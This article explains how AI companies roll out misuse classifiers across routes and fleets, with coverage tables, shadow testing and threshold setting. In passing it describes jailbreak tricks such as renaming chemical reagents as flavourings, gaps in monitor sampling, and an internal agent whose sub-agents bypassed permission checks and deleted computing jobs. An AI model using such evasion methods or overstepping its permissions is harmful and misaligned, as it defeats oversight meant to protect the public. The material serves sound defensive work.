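# Introducing new AI safeguards in stages across many deployments

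## What AI safeguards are and why they are switched on in stages

An AI safeguard is any mechanism, inside or outside a model, that prevents, detects or limits harmful use or harmful behaviour. Companies that serve large language models to the public run several at once. They train the model to refuse certain requests, automatically filter its inputs and outputs, restrict who may hold an account, and have staff review suspicious conversations afterwards. The filters change often, because more capable models bring new dangers and attackers find ways round old defences. A new filter can also block harmless requests, so a cautious company tries it on a little real traffic before extending it to the rest. Software engineers have released ordinary changes this way for years, but releasing a safeguard in stages delays its protection for the remaining traffic.

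### The path of a request

Some safeguards apply before anyone types a question. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the term "access control" for rules about who may use a model and what the model may access. A company might give verified medical researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely than the public version does.

Requests usually pass through a *classifier*, a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or answer falls in a forbidden category. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one that checks the prompt by itself and then checks the whole conversation as the model writes, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time. An earlier Anthropic system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Attackers exploited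 this by having the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which made the answer look innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. Hired testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 attempts and 2 in the newer one over 226,000, about half the rate, though both counts are small. The newer design used about 50% more computing.

Companies design these checks largely around how much computing they need. A *text monitor* is a second language model that reads the conversation. A *probe* is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model already computes to produce an answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for a model from the researchers' company, Reflection AI. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful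 passages in their test, against 72.7% for a text monitor, with both set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations. Running it on one extra processor slowed the service's output by 0.6%. Probes have more often been less accurate than text monitors, so companies pair them with a larger model. In the final Anthropic design, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a bigger classifier, and the verdict is based on a weighted mix of the two scores. Google DeepMind put probes into public versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a version with a language model as backup, in which the probe decided clear cases alone and called on the larger model only for scores in between.

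The model itself is the next layer. Developers train it on examples of refusals and reward it for answers that follow their policies. This training helps, but it doesn't make the model refuse every harmful request. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, for example by rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. A *universal* jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, and Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop this kind.

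Refusal is only one possible response to a classifier's flag. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer. It can also issue a warning or close the account. Another option is a *fallback*, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. For example, a student's question about growing bacteria might go to an older model that is less able to help someone make a weapon.

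Some misuse looks harmless one message at a time, so developers also review logs afterwards. Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries, then examines each account's summaries for things like automated influence campaigns. Stored conversations also let a developer find misuse that its real-time classifiers missed, though the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that storing them reduces users' privacy. In September 2026, OpenAI described much the same arrangement for its GPT-6 Astra model, with trained refusals, then classifiers, then offline detection and disruption of the people behind the abuse. OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety document published with the model, also describes monitoring the model's own conduct whenever outside customers let it use tools.

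### Two kinds of error

Most of these classifiers produce a score, and the company picks a threshold above which it acts. Any threshold will produce some errors. A *false positive* is a harmless request that the safeguard flags, as when a nurse who wants to avoid giving a lethal dose of a drug asks what that dose is and is refused. A *miss* is a harmful request that the safeguard lets through, as when someone obtains instructions for a poison by presenting it as a recipe. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Kramár and colleagues found this especially difficult in computer security, where requests to attack a system look very similar to requests to defend one. A company can accept only so many false positives because, as Alfano and colleagues point out, blocking too many conversations makes the service unusable.

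Harmful requests are also rare, so most of the requests that even a good classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose an invented example service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100, or 1 in 100,000, are seriously harmful. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the harmful requests are spread evenly across users and across the day, although real attackers cluster. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live traffic for a month, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Applied to the example service as a rough guide, that rate would produce 5,000 flags a day. Even if all 100 harmful requests were among them, the other 4,900, or 98%, would be false positives. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38% of live traffic, which would mean 38,000 refusals a day at the example service.

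Neither rate says anything about misses. A classifier could flag 5,000 requests a day and still let most of the 100 through.

### From one request to a fleet

A *route* is a path by which requests reach a model, such as a phone app. A *fleet* is all the routes and models that a company operates. It might include the phone app, the API through which other firms' software calls the model, a copy hosted by a cloud partner, and the tools that staff use.

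Protection can differ considerably from route to route, sometimes on purpose. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its generally released models, including Claude Fable 5, have real-time classifiers against prohibited hacking, while outside security testers and some early-access partners work with those safeguards reduced. It was also building controls to keep its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A company therefore tells readers little by announcing a new classifier unless it also gives the classifier's *coverage*, the share of a stated total (requests, accounts or routes) on which a safeguard runs in a stated mode.

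A classifier can run without affecting users. In *shadow mode*, it runs on real traffic and the company records its results without acting on them. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In *blocking mode*, the system stops or redirects requests that the classifier flags. Engineers can switch between the two modes with a *feature flag*, a setting that turns a function on or off for chosen traffic without a new code release. For example, they might set the classifier to block requests on free accounts but only record results on business accounts until the company has notified those customers.

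### Where canary releases come from

The standard way to extend a change from a little traffic to all of it comes from ordinary software. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on site reliability (keeping large online services running), describes canarying as releasing a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners once took underground because the birds succumbed to poisonous gas before people did. In software, the *canary* is the small share of traffic that receives the change first, and engineers compare it with the rest, the control. For example, they might send a new checkout page to 5% of shoppers and compare their failed payments with everyone else's.

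Safeguards are switched on in stages to limit how many users a bad change reaches. Google traces most of its incidents to pushes of new code or new settings, and no test environment matches live traffic exactly, so testing will miss some faults. Google gives the example of a release that fails 20% of the requests it handles. If the release receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%, and engineers learn the same thing about the fault with a twentieth of the damage. They need to check the canary, the small share of traffic on the new release, separately because an overall error rate of 1% can pass for background noise.

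If the change seems to work in the canary, engineers extend it along a *ramp*, the planned series of steps from the canary to all traffic. A ramp might cover 1% of traffic on Monday, 10% on Wednesday and all of it the week after. Google recommends a small first stage judged on obvious signs such as crashes, followed by larger stages to build confidence. If problems appear in the canary, engineers usually perform a *rollback*, a return to the previous version. For example, they might restore the old checkout page within minutes of seeing payments fail.

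The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that blocks too much, and Google's method works as designed for this kind of fault. If a badly tuned classifier wrongly blocked 2% of requests on the example service, it would turn away 200,000 requests a day if switched on everywhere, but only 10,000 a day in a 5% canary.

### Where a safeguard differs from an ordinary feature

Shoppers outside the checkout canary lose little by waiting, because the old page still works, but requests outside a safeguard's canary go without the safeguard. On the example service, a 5% canary would contain about 5 of the day's 100 harmful requests. Even a classifier that never missed would leave the other 95 unchecked each day, or 665 over a week's pause at that step. Keeping the canary small limits the damage from false positives, but it limits the protection too. A slow ramp does little harm if the model's own training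 already makes it refuse most of those 95 requests, but much more if the company is adding the classifier because that training fails.

The canary reveals false positives sooner than it reveals misses. For ordinary software, *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, contrasts a canary rollout, which should finish in minutes or hours, with an A/B test (a comparison of two versions to see which performs better), which can need days of data. A 5% canary on the example service handles 500,000 requests a day, so a surge of false positives would show within the hour. But only 5 of those daily requests are harmful, and they aren't labeled, so a company could wait weeks and still not know whether the classifier catches half of them or nearly all.

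Some users try to defeat a safeguard while it is being tested, which doesn't happen with a new checkout page. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) describes cases of people abusing Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and it includes only the cases the company found and chose to publish. Attackers learn, so a good result in the first week of a ramp may not hold in the tenth. They can also look for a route that the safeguard has not reached. Companies attack their own systems to try to find weaknesses first. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier design and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours' work, and no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of processor time) of automated searching for universal jailbreaks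 and says the search would continue for as long as the model was in service. That commitment is sensible, and it implies that testing before launch cannot establish whether a safeguard will hold. Kramár and colleagues report that the techniques used in their own probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

It is also hard to notice when a safeguard is off. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as new code that makes an externally visible change, and faults in such changes tend to be visible too. Its canary example relies on this, since the faulty release can be detected by the error codes it returns. A classifier that is off returns no error codes. Every request gets a normal answer, perhaps slightly faster, so an automatic comparison of error rates and response times would pass the unprotected version. Users may write to customer support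 when an innocent question is blocked, but they will not report getting an answer the classifier was meant to withhold.

A sudden drop in flags can also show that a safeguard is off, if someone is tracking them. On the example service, flags would fall from 5,000 a day to none, which would be obvious on a chart. On a staff tool with 1,000 requests a day, the same classifier would produce about one flag every two days, so a day with none would look normal. Tracking flags also depends on working logs. At Anthropic, a single setting disabled both blocking and logging on contractor platforms for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Safeguards elsewhere in the business can also fail unnoticed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's admission that filters meant to keep certain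 transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several model generations "without anyone noticing". A lack of alerts is reassuring only on routes where the company has checked that alerts work, so it needs to know which routes it has.

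## Listing every route to a model and what protects it

A coverage table has a row for each route to a model and a column for each safeguard, and each cell gives the mode in which that safeguard runs on that route. A company needs the table before a rollout because it must decide what counts as all traffic before it can switch a classifier on for 10% of it. Making the table can also reveal routes that everyone forgot. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk assessment that left out the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on those platforms at the time.

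### Drawing the table

Five entries cover most cells. *Blocking* is the blocking mode described earlier and *recording only* is shadow mode, both applied to every request. *Sampled* means the safeguard runs on a fraction of requests, and the cell should give the fraction. *Absent* means it doesn't run, either because it can't work on that route or because nobody connected it. *Exempt* means it could run but someone decided to leave that route's users out. The safeguard doesn't run in either of the last two cases, but whoever granted an exemption can explain it.

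Take again the invented service with 10 million requests a day, and suppose that they arrive by six routes.

| Route | Requests a day | Biology classifier | Hacking classifier | Later review of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and web app | 6,000,000 | Blocking | Blocking | Sampled, 10% |
| API, ordinary customers | 2,400,000 | Blocking | Recording only | Sampled, 10% |
| API, vetted biology labs | 20,000 | Exempt | Blocking | Recording only |
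| Cloud partner, no data retention | 1,480,000 | Blocking, old version | Absent | Absent |
| Staff tool | 1,000 | Recording only | Exempt | Sampled, 25% |
| Contractor platform | 99,000 | Absent | Blocking | Absent |

The biology classifier blocks on only three of the six routes, but those three carry 98.8% of requests. The company could truthfully publish either figure, so a reader needs to know whether it counted routes or requests. Only 84% of requests get the current version of the classifier, because the cloud partner still runs the old one. The hacking classifier blocks on routes that carry 61% of requests.

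Each row should cover people who are all subject to the same safeguards. The API has two rows here because the vetted labs are exempt from a classifier that applies to ordinary customers. If the app's paying subscribers had a looser hacking classifier than its free users, the app would need two rows too.

A company that serves several models needs a table for each, with a separate entry for every route, so that it can record where protections differ. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5 has the broader blocking classifiers, and Mythos 5 is open only to invited organisations. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's defences against distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers, applied only to Fable 5. A bug had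 also weakened one of these defences on a single route for a few days after the launch.

Finding every route is harder than recording what protects it. Product managers can list the apps and the API from memory, so the forgotten routes tend to be internal. It is safer to start from the servers that run the model and check which systems can send them requests. Every key or account the servers accept belongs to some route, so if nobody can match one to a listed route, the list is incomplete.

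Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff and systems shows how finely a company may have to divide one route. The appendix on internal monitoring in its *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) separates checks made afterwards from controls that block. For the checks made afterwards, ai.rud.is lists the share of traffic that each monitor covers. One monitor covers only the model's output, and another also covers the prompt.

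| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output | All |
| Answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Consequential tool actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

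The rates differ more than a thousandfold, so simply calling this traffic "monitored" would be misleading. At 0.2%, a single harmful request has a 1 in 500 chance of review. If an agent made 100 such requests and the system sampled each one independently, the chance of catching at least one would be about 18%. A further automated stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers, who read them. In February and March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking this monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

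### Why protection differs between routes

Some differences affect only what happens after a classifier flags a request. When Fable 5's hacking classifiers flag one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. This fallback is automatic in Claude's apps, but API customers have to configure it. Both routes count as blocking, because Fable 5 doesn't answer the flagged request on either. The difference still matters to harmless users. If a classifier flags a request to check a login page for weaknesses, someone using the app gets an answer from Opus 4.8, but a programmer whose company never set up the fallback doesn't. A note beside the cell is enough to record this.

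Contracts about data cause a more serious difference. Some business customers have agreements that the AI company will keep none of their conversations. Classifiers can still check these requests as they arrive, but staff can't review them later, which is why the cloud partner's last cell in the example is "absent". Without that review, the company can miss misuse when each message seems harmless on its own.

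Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, including those of customers who previously had no retention. According to ai.rud.is, another reason for the change is that someone who steals a customer's API key can use it to attack that customer. Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. That is a good reason to keep some records, and security teams elsewhere keep logs for the same reason. The customers still lose a privacy protection they had chosen, and the blog's author expects some heavily regulated ones to leave.

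Companies also deliberately exempt some users, such as verified medical researchers, from a safeguard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including exemptions from certain classifier actions for vetted organisations. Anthropic continues to monitor these users and reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on if it sees misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that staff vet applicants by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its own information. Information security matters because a thief who steals an exempt organisation's API key may get the exemption too. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, especially for markets in keys from exempt organisations.

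Cloud partners may run the same classifier as the company's own products but receive new versions later, even though the May 2025 document describes real-time classifiers as consistent across third-party environments. It also describes some technical differences in how later monitoring works there.

Anthropic's biology classifier update of 6 August 2026 reached the company's own products first, with three cloud services (Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry) to follow. Anthropic had retrained the classifier to flag fewer harmless biology questions while still flagging harmful ones, so the update loosened the safeguard. During the delay, the cloud services kept running the older, stricter classifier, so a biology student using one of them might still have been refused an answer that the Claude app would now give.

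A late update can prolong needless refusals or leave a route with weaker protection, depending on what the update changes. Suppose the example service's cloud partner gets an update three weeks late. If the old classifier refuses 0.38% of requests and the new one 0.05%, rates Anthropic measured for two of its own systems, the delay causes about 4,900 extra refusals a day on that route, nearly all of harmless requests. If the update instead closes a newly discovered jailbreak, the delay weakens protection. The partner's route carries about 15 of the day's 100 harmful requests, so about 310 would be checked by the weaker classifier over the three weeks. The true number could be higher, because attackers who learn of the delay can move to the slower route. Cells should therefore give the version of each safeguard as well as its mode.

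Staff tools often have weaker protection because employees build and test the safeguards themselves. These tools can also run agents that start other agents, which may escape the monitoring that covers ordinary use. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and one sub-agent deleted many computing jobs. Staff learned of the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. Anthropic later introduced monitoring, and by the end of August 2026 it had extended this to most other internal use of agents running on its most advanced models.

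### Eleven months without a biology classifier

Anthropic pays outside companies to supply people who talk to its models and judge the answers. In May 2025 it released its first model with classifiers meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026. The Next Web, drawing on section 4 of the Risk Report, reports that this gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, or around 400,000 exchanges a day and about 2,700 per person. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating fixed answers.

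The cause was a feature flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the log of the classifiers' results. If it had turned off only blocking, the platforms would have been in recording-only mode, and reviewers would have received the flagged conversations. Instead they received nothing, just as they would have if every user had behaved well. The only way to find the missing flags was to go back to the raw transcripts.

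Anthropic left the vetting of these people to the vendors, and it wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking to make an already known chemical or biological weapon. By its own account, such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026. A job in *red-teaming*, where testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers out of a model, would have been enough.

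The gap was open when Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, which "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since revised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, this revision concerns known chemical and biological weapons. The August report also raised the rating for misalignment (the danger that a model itself pursues harmful aims) from "very low" to "low", but that change was due to recent incidents in hacking tests.

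The omission matters more than the small change in rating. In the month the gap began, Anthropic described its classifiers as consistent across third-party environments. That may well have been accurate for the cloud services, but a statement about the routes on a company's list is not evidence that a platform the company never listed is protected.

In a separate failure, a few contractors gained access to models they were not supposed to use. Anthropic confirmed in April 2026, after an outside tip, that they had exploited a weakness in a data collection platform to get an API key, which worked for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no blocking biology classifiers. A coverage table would have had no row for this route. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed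 the route the same day. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

### What the later scan could establish

Anthropic could still examine the period because it had kept transcripts. It used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people sent and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, which used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

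They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It expects an amateur to need dozens of questions over weeks or months to get substantial help with a weapon, though it said in its 2025 safeguards report that it was somewhat uncertain whether a shorter exchange could be enough.

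The scan is decent evidence against blatant misuse. A contractor who openly and repeatedly asked how to grow and spread a dangerous bacterium would probably have been among the 62. The scan is weaker evidence against misuse by a careful person, since the flagged transcripts don't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate this from red-teaming records, because it knows testers asked for dangerous biology in many of those conversations and could count how many of these Sonnet 5 flagged. A high share would make the scan more convincing, although real attackers may write differently from testers.

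Short conversations can also hide misuse. Anthropic justifies 30-day retention on the grounds that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests that each look harmless. The average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges, enough to spread a project over dozens of short conversations, and a scan that judges each transcript separately could pass all of them. To rule this out, staff would have to group the transcripts by person and look at each person's questions together.

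The red-teaming transcripts deserve particular suspicion, because Anthropic itself identified a red-teaming job as a way in for an attacker. Staff read 30 of the 378, or about 8%. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse under cover of testing, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 43% of the time. A company of Anthropic's size could have read all 378 with modest effort, and doing so would have covered the most obvious place to hide misuse. The readers would still have had to tell an attacker's question from a tester's, which may be impossible when both ask for the same thing.

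A scan can also miss incidents because the relevant transcripts were never included. In another investigation, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30, 2026, it described three incidents from that search. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first search worked from an incomplete list, which is the same mistake as leaving a platform out of a risk report.

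Anthropic wrote that the discovery of the contractor case pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Other companies may also have gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards.

### Checks that expose a silent gap

Several routine checks could have exposed the contractor gap within days. The most direct is to send trigger requests, which the classifier is known to flag, through every route each day and compare each result with the one expected from the table. A trigger request could be a question from an old test set. A blocking route should reject it, while a recording-only route should answer it and send a record to the reviewers' queue. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an unsigned commentary on the site yage.ai, recommends this kind of test and says a company should treat the whole safeguard as compromised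 if a single trigger request gets through.

The example service could send five trigger requests for each of its two classifiers through each of its six routes. That is 60 requests a day, a negligible share of its 10 million. But the tests must come from accounts with the same settings as real users' accounts. If engineers had tested Anthropic's classifiers from an ordinary API account in May 2025, every test would have passed even though the contractor platforms were unprotected. A test from a contractor's account would have received a normal answer and left no record, so somebody could have started looking for the flag the same day.

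Outside researchers have used planted inputs to check promises about data. In November 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies that run models, responded to a test in which security researchers used canary tokens (unrelated to canary releases). A canary token is a unique piece of planted data, such as a fake password, that alerts its owner if someone uses it. The researchers reported that some of the companies had had data compromised or had shown signs of breaking their own data policies. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the service dropped three of the companies and removed 125 endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) from its list of those that keep no data. It removed some of the 125 only as a precaution, so the number doesn't measure how many broke their promises. The case shows that a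 company can't fill in a partner's cell just by reading the contract.

Trigger requests show that a classifier is on, but not that it checks all the traffic. It might check the first message of each conversation and skip the rest, or miss one of the platform's ten servers. Both faults show up if the servers that run the model count the requests they answer, the classifier counts the requests it checks, and a program compares the two totals every day. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the comparison would have shown an average of about 400,000 requests served and none screened.

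The comparison also works on routes with too little traffic for a count of flags to be useful, such as the example service's staff tool. If the servers answered 1,000 requests there and the classifier checked none, the fault is obvious. The two counts must come from separate systems, because if the classifier reported both, the setting that turned it off would also disable the comparison. Billing records are a good independent source, because a company has other reasons to keep them accurate.

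The yage.ai commentary proposes a stricter version, in which a separate service writes a permanent receipt for each request before the model handles it. The receipt would include the version of the settings in force, and a program would later match receipts against completed requests. The receipts would also help staff reconstruct failures, but the separate service could itself break or slow requests down. For most routes, a daily comparison of totals would take less work and would detect a gap as large as Anthropic's. The trigger requests are still necessary because neither method detects when a classifier checks every request but its verdicts are ignored.

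Blocking and recording should have separate switches, so that turning off blocking doesn't affect the records. Testers sometimes have good reason to turn blocking off, since they can't study a model's dangerous answers if a classifier blocks those answers, but they rarely have a reason to turn off the record of what the classifier would have done. If a record would be too sensitive to keep, a count of checks and flags would still show that the classifier was running.

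A new route should also start with every safeguard in blocking mode, and anyone who wants less protection should have to request it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If engineers connect a new contractor platform and forget about the classifiers, the classifiers run anyway, and a red-teamer who needs them off complains the same day. If the safeguards were off by default, nobody would complain, because nothing would block the contractors' questions. Legitimate testers would lose some time, but that seems minor compared with eleven months without a classifier.

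Every exemption should have a reason, a named owner who can explain why the classifier is off, and an end date that forces someone to ask. If Anthropic's internal flag had carried a 90-day limit when the gap began in May 2025, it would have lapsed in August, eight months before the gap ended, unless somebody had renewed it. Renewal can become a formality, so the person who approves it should see how many people and requests the exemption now covers. They may decide differently about a flag that an engineer requested for a few colleagues if it now covers 50,000 outside contractors.

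## Testing a safeguard silently on real traffic

Once a company knows its routes, it can run a new classifier on them in shadow mode, without blocking anything, to learn how often the classifier would have blocked users. Test sets predict this rate poorly. Anthropic tuned two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that on live traffic, one refused 0.073% of requests and the other 0.038%.

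### Copying requests and keeping records

The servers answer each request as usual and send a copy of the request to the new classifier, along with the model's answer if the classifier evaluates whole conversations. Users don't wait for the result, so the classifier can run later on spare machines. Probes are harder to run separately from the live service because they need the main model's activations.

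The copies should come from every route, since people use different products for different things. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on data from one Google product and deliberately tested them on traffic from another.

Engineers should record the classifier's score as well as its verdict, so that they can work out how many requests any other threshold would have flagged without running the traffic again. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system for keeping its AI agents to their intended jobs, so that a ride-booking assistant, for example, doesn't give medical advice. The system logs the decision, the policy version and the delay for every interaction, but keeps the text only for a sample, which Uber redacts or minimises and later deletes.

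People who grade a safeguard's verdicts need the text it judged. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* explains how customers of the web security company can test its filter for AI applications. In log mode, the filter stores an encrypted copy of each full request it flags. It doesn't store the model's answers, so a reviewer can see that a request looked like an attack but not whether the attack worked. Where traffic is covered by a no-retention agreement, a company may be able to count the flagged requests but not read them.

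The version tested silently should be the same version that later blocks traffic. Uber freezes a copy of each policy and uses that copy from shadow mode through full enforcement. Cloudflare's log mode applies three broad fixed rules, and customers write their own blocking rules after seeing the results. That is a reasonable way to explore, but customers still need to test their finished rules without blocking.

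### Grading a sample

Pal and colleagues warn that neither the flag rate nor the rate at which a new policy disagrees with the old one is an error rate, since either policy could be wrong. Uber therefore has a stronger model judge the interactions without seeing the safeguard's verdict. Independent adjudicators then settle the cases where the model and the safeguard disagree. They also review a sample where the two agree, because both could make the same mistake, such as treating every question about botulism as a request for a weapon.

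Misses are much harder to find. Suppose the classifier catches half of the 100 harmful requests that the example service receives each day. The other 50 are among nearly 10 million unflagged requests, so about 1 in 200,000 unflagged requests is harmful. A team that read 10,000 of these at random would have only a 5% chance of finding one.

It makes more sense to read requests that scored just below the threshold, or that the existing classifier flagged and the shadow classifier passed. The team can also send known attacks through the shadow classifier and count how many it flags, although they will learn little from this about attacks nobody has thought of yet.

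### Setting the threshold

One approach is to limit false positives and then catch as many attacks as possible within that limit. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first Anthropic paper on the method, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds for their prompt and answer classifiers. They allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations, 5% on single-turn ones, and 5 extra points on OR-Bench, a test for needless refusals.

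Kramár and colleagues instead weight each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average. They give the false positive rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. The false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks has a weight of only 2, because they consider an occasional mistake there acceptable. The table applies the first two weights to three invented thresholds.

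| Threshold | Ordinary requests flagged | Attacks missed | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1% | 30% | 50 × 0.1 + 5 × 30 = 155 |
| Middle | 1% | 15% | 50 × 1 + 5 × 15 = 125 |
| Low | 3% | 10% | 50 × 3 + 5 × 10 = 200 |

The middle threshold scores best, but on the example service it would flag 100,000 ordinary requests a day. Under the formula, one missed harmful request counts as much as 10,000 false positives, even though false positives have ten times the weight of misses. This is because the weights apply to rates, and the service receives about 100,000 ordinary requests for every harmful one. That trade-off may be right for help with a biological weapon, but it is hard to defend for help with a minor website prank. A company should work out what its weights imply in daily numbers of requests before it accepts the threshold they produce.

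### Agreeing in advance what permits blocking

The people who decide whether a classifier is ready often built it, so they may be tempted to explain away a bad result. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an independent researcher's small-scale attempt to prevent this. Wu's detector looks for fluent but false reports from an AI agent system, such as a "platform crisis" invented from error pages. Before reading the data from the silent test, Wu wrote down the conditions for switching the detector on. It had to have no recurring false alarm left unfixed, cost almost nothing on days without flags, and have either one confirmed catch or a period with no flags at all.

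On its first run, the detector mistook repeated star ratings from about ten sources for filler text, and it would have done so every day. Wu fixed this the same day. The detector then flagged nothing for 26 days, so Wu switched it on, and it flagged nothing in the 12 recorded days that followed. Wu reports its precision, the share of flags that are correct, as undefined because there were no flags, and because "no false positives" would have been true but misleading.

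Wu could reasonably accept a period without flags because changing one setting would reverse the decision. That would be a bad rule for a misuse classifier on a large service. If the example service's classifier flagged nothing for a month, it would most likely be broken. The company could instead require it to catch 90% of known attacks sent during the test while flagging less than 0.1% of real requests on every route. At Uber, a candidate must meet set standards for security, usefulness, reliability and delay, and a person must approve it before it starts enforcing on a limited scale.

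Wu also found that the switch didn't work. The program never loaded the file with the mode setting, so it would have stayed in shadow mode whatever the setting was. After Wu fixed that, the detector's verdicts still arrived too late to change the scores. For a day, the reports described the detector as active when it had no effect. A trigger request sent just after the switch would catch both faults, if somebody checks what the user receives and not just the log.

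### Two versions of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on conversations that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The list might permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbid explaining how to purify restricted ones. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product.

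Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, and used 23.7% more computing. The team also tested it on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai's free and paying users. It refused 19 more conversations than the model alone, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic said in its February 2025 announcement that this increase was not statistically significant.

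In Constitutional Classifiers++, the version from January 2026, a probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The probe smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Anthropic built the larger classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the larger classifier at 45%. The probe can be overcautious because flagging an exchange uses some extra computing but doesn't itself lead to a refusal. The two also tend to make different mistakes, so they do better together than either does alone.

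In the shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the full system flagged 0.05% of requests, fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges the probe forwarded. Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three earlier designs.

| Design | Computing used by the safeguard (oldest = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
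| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

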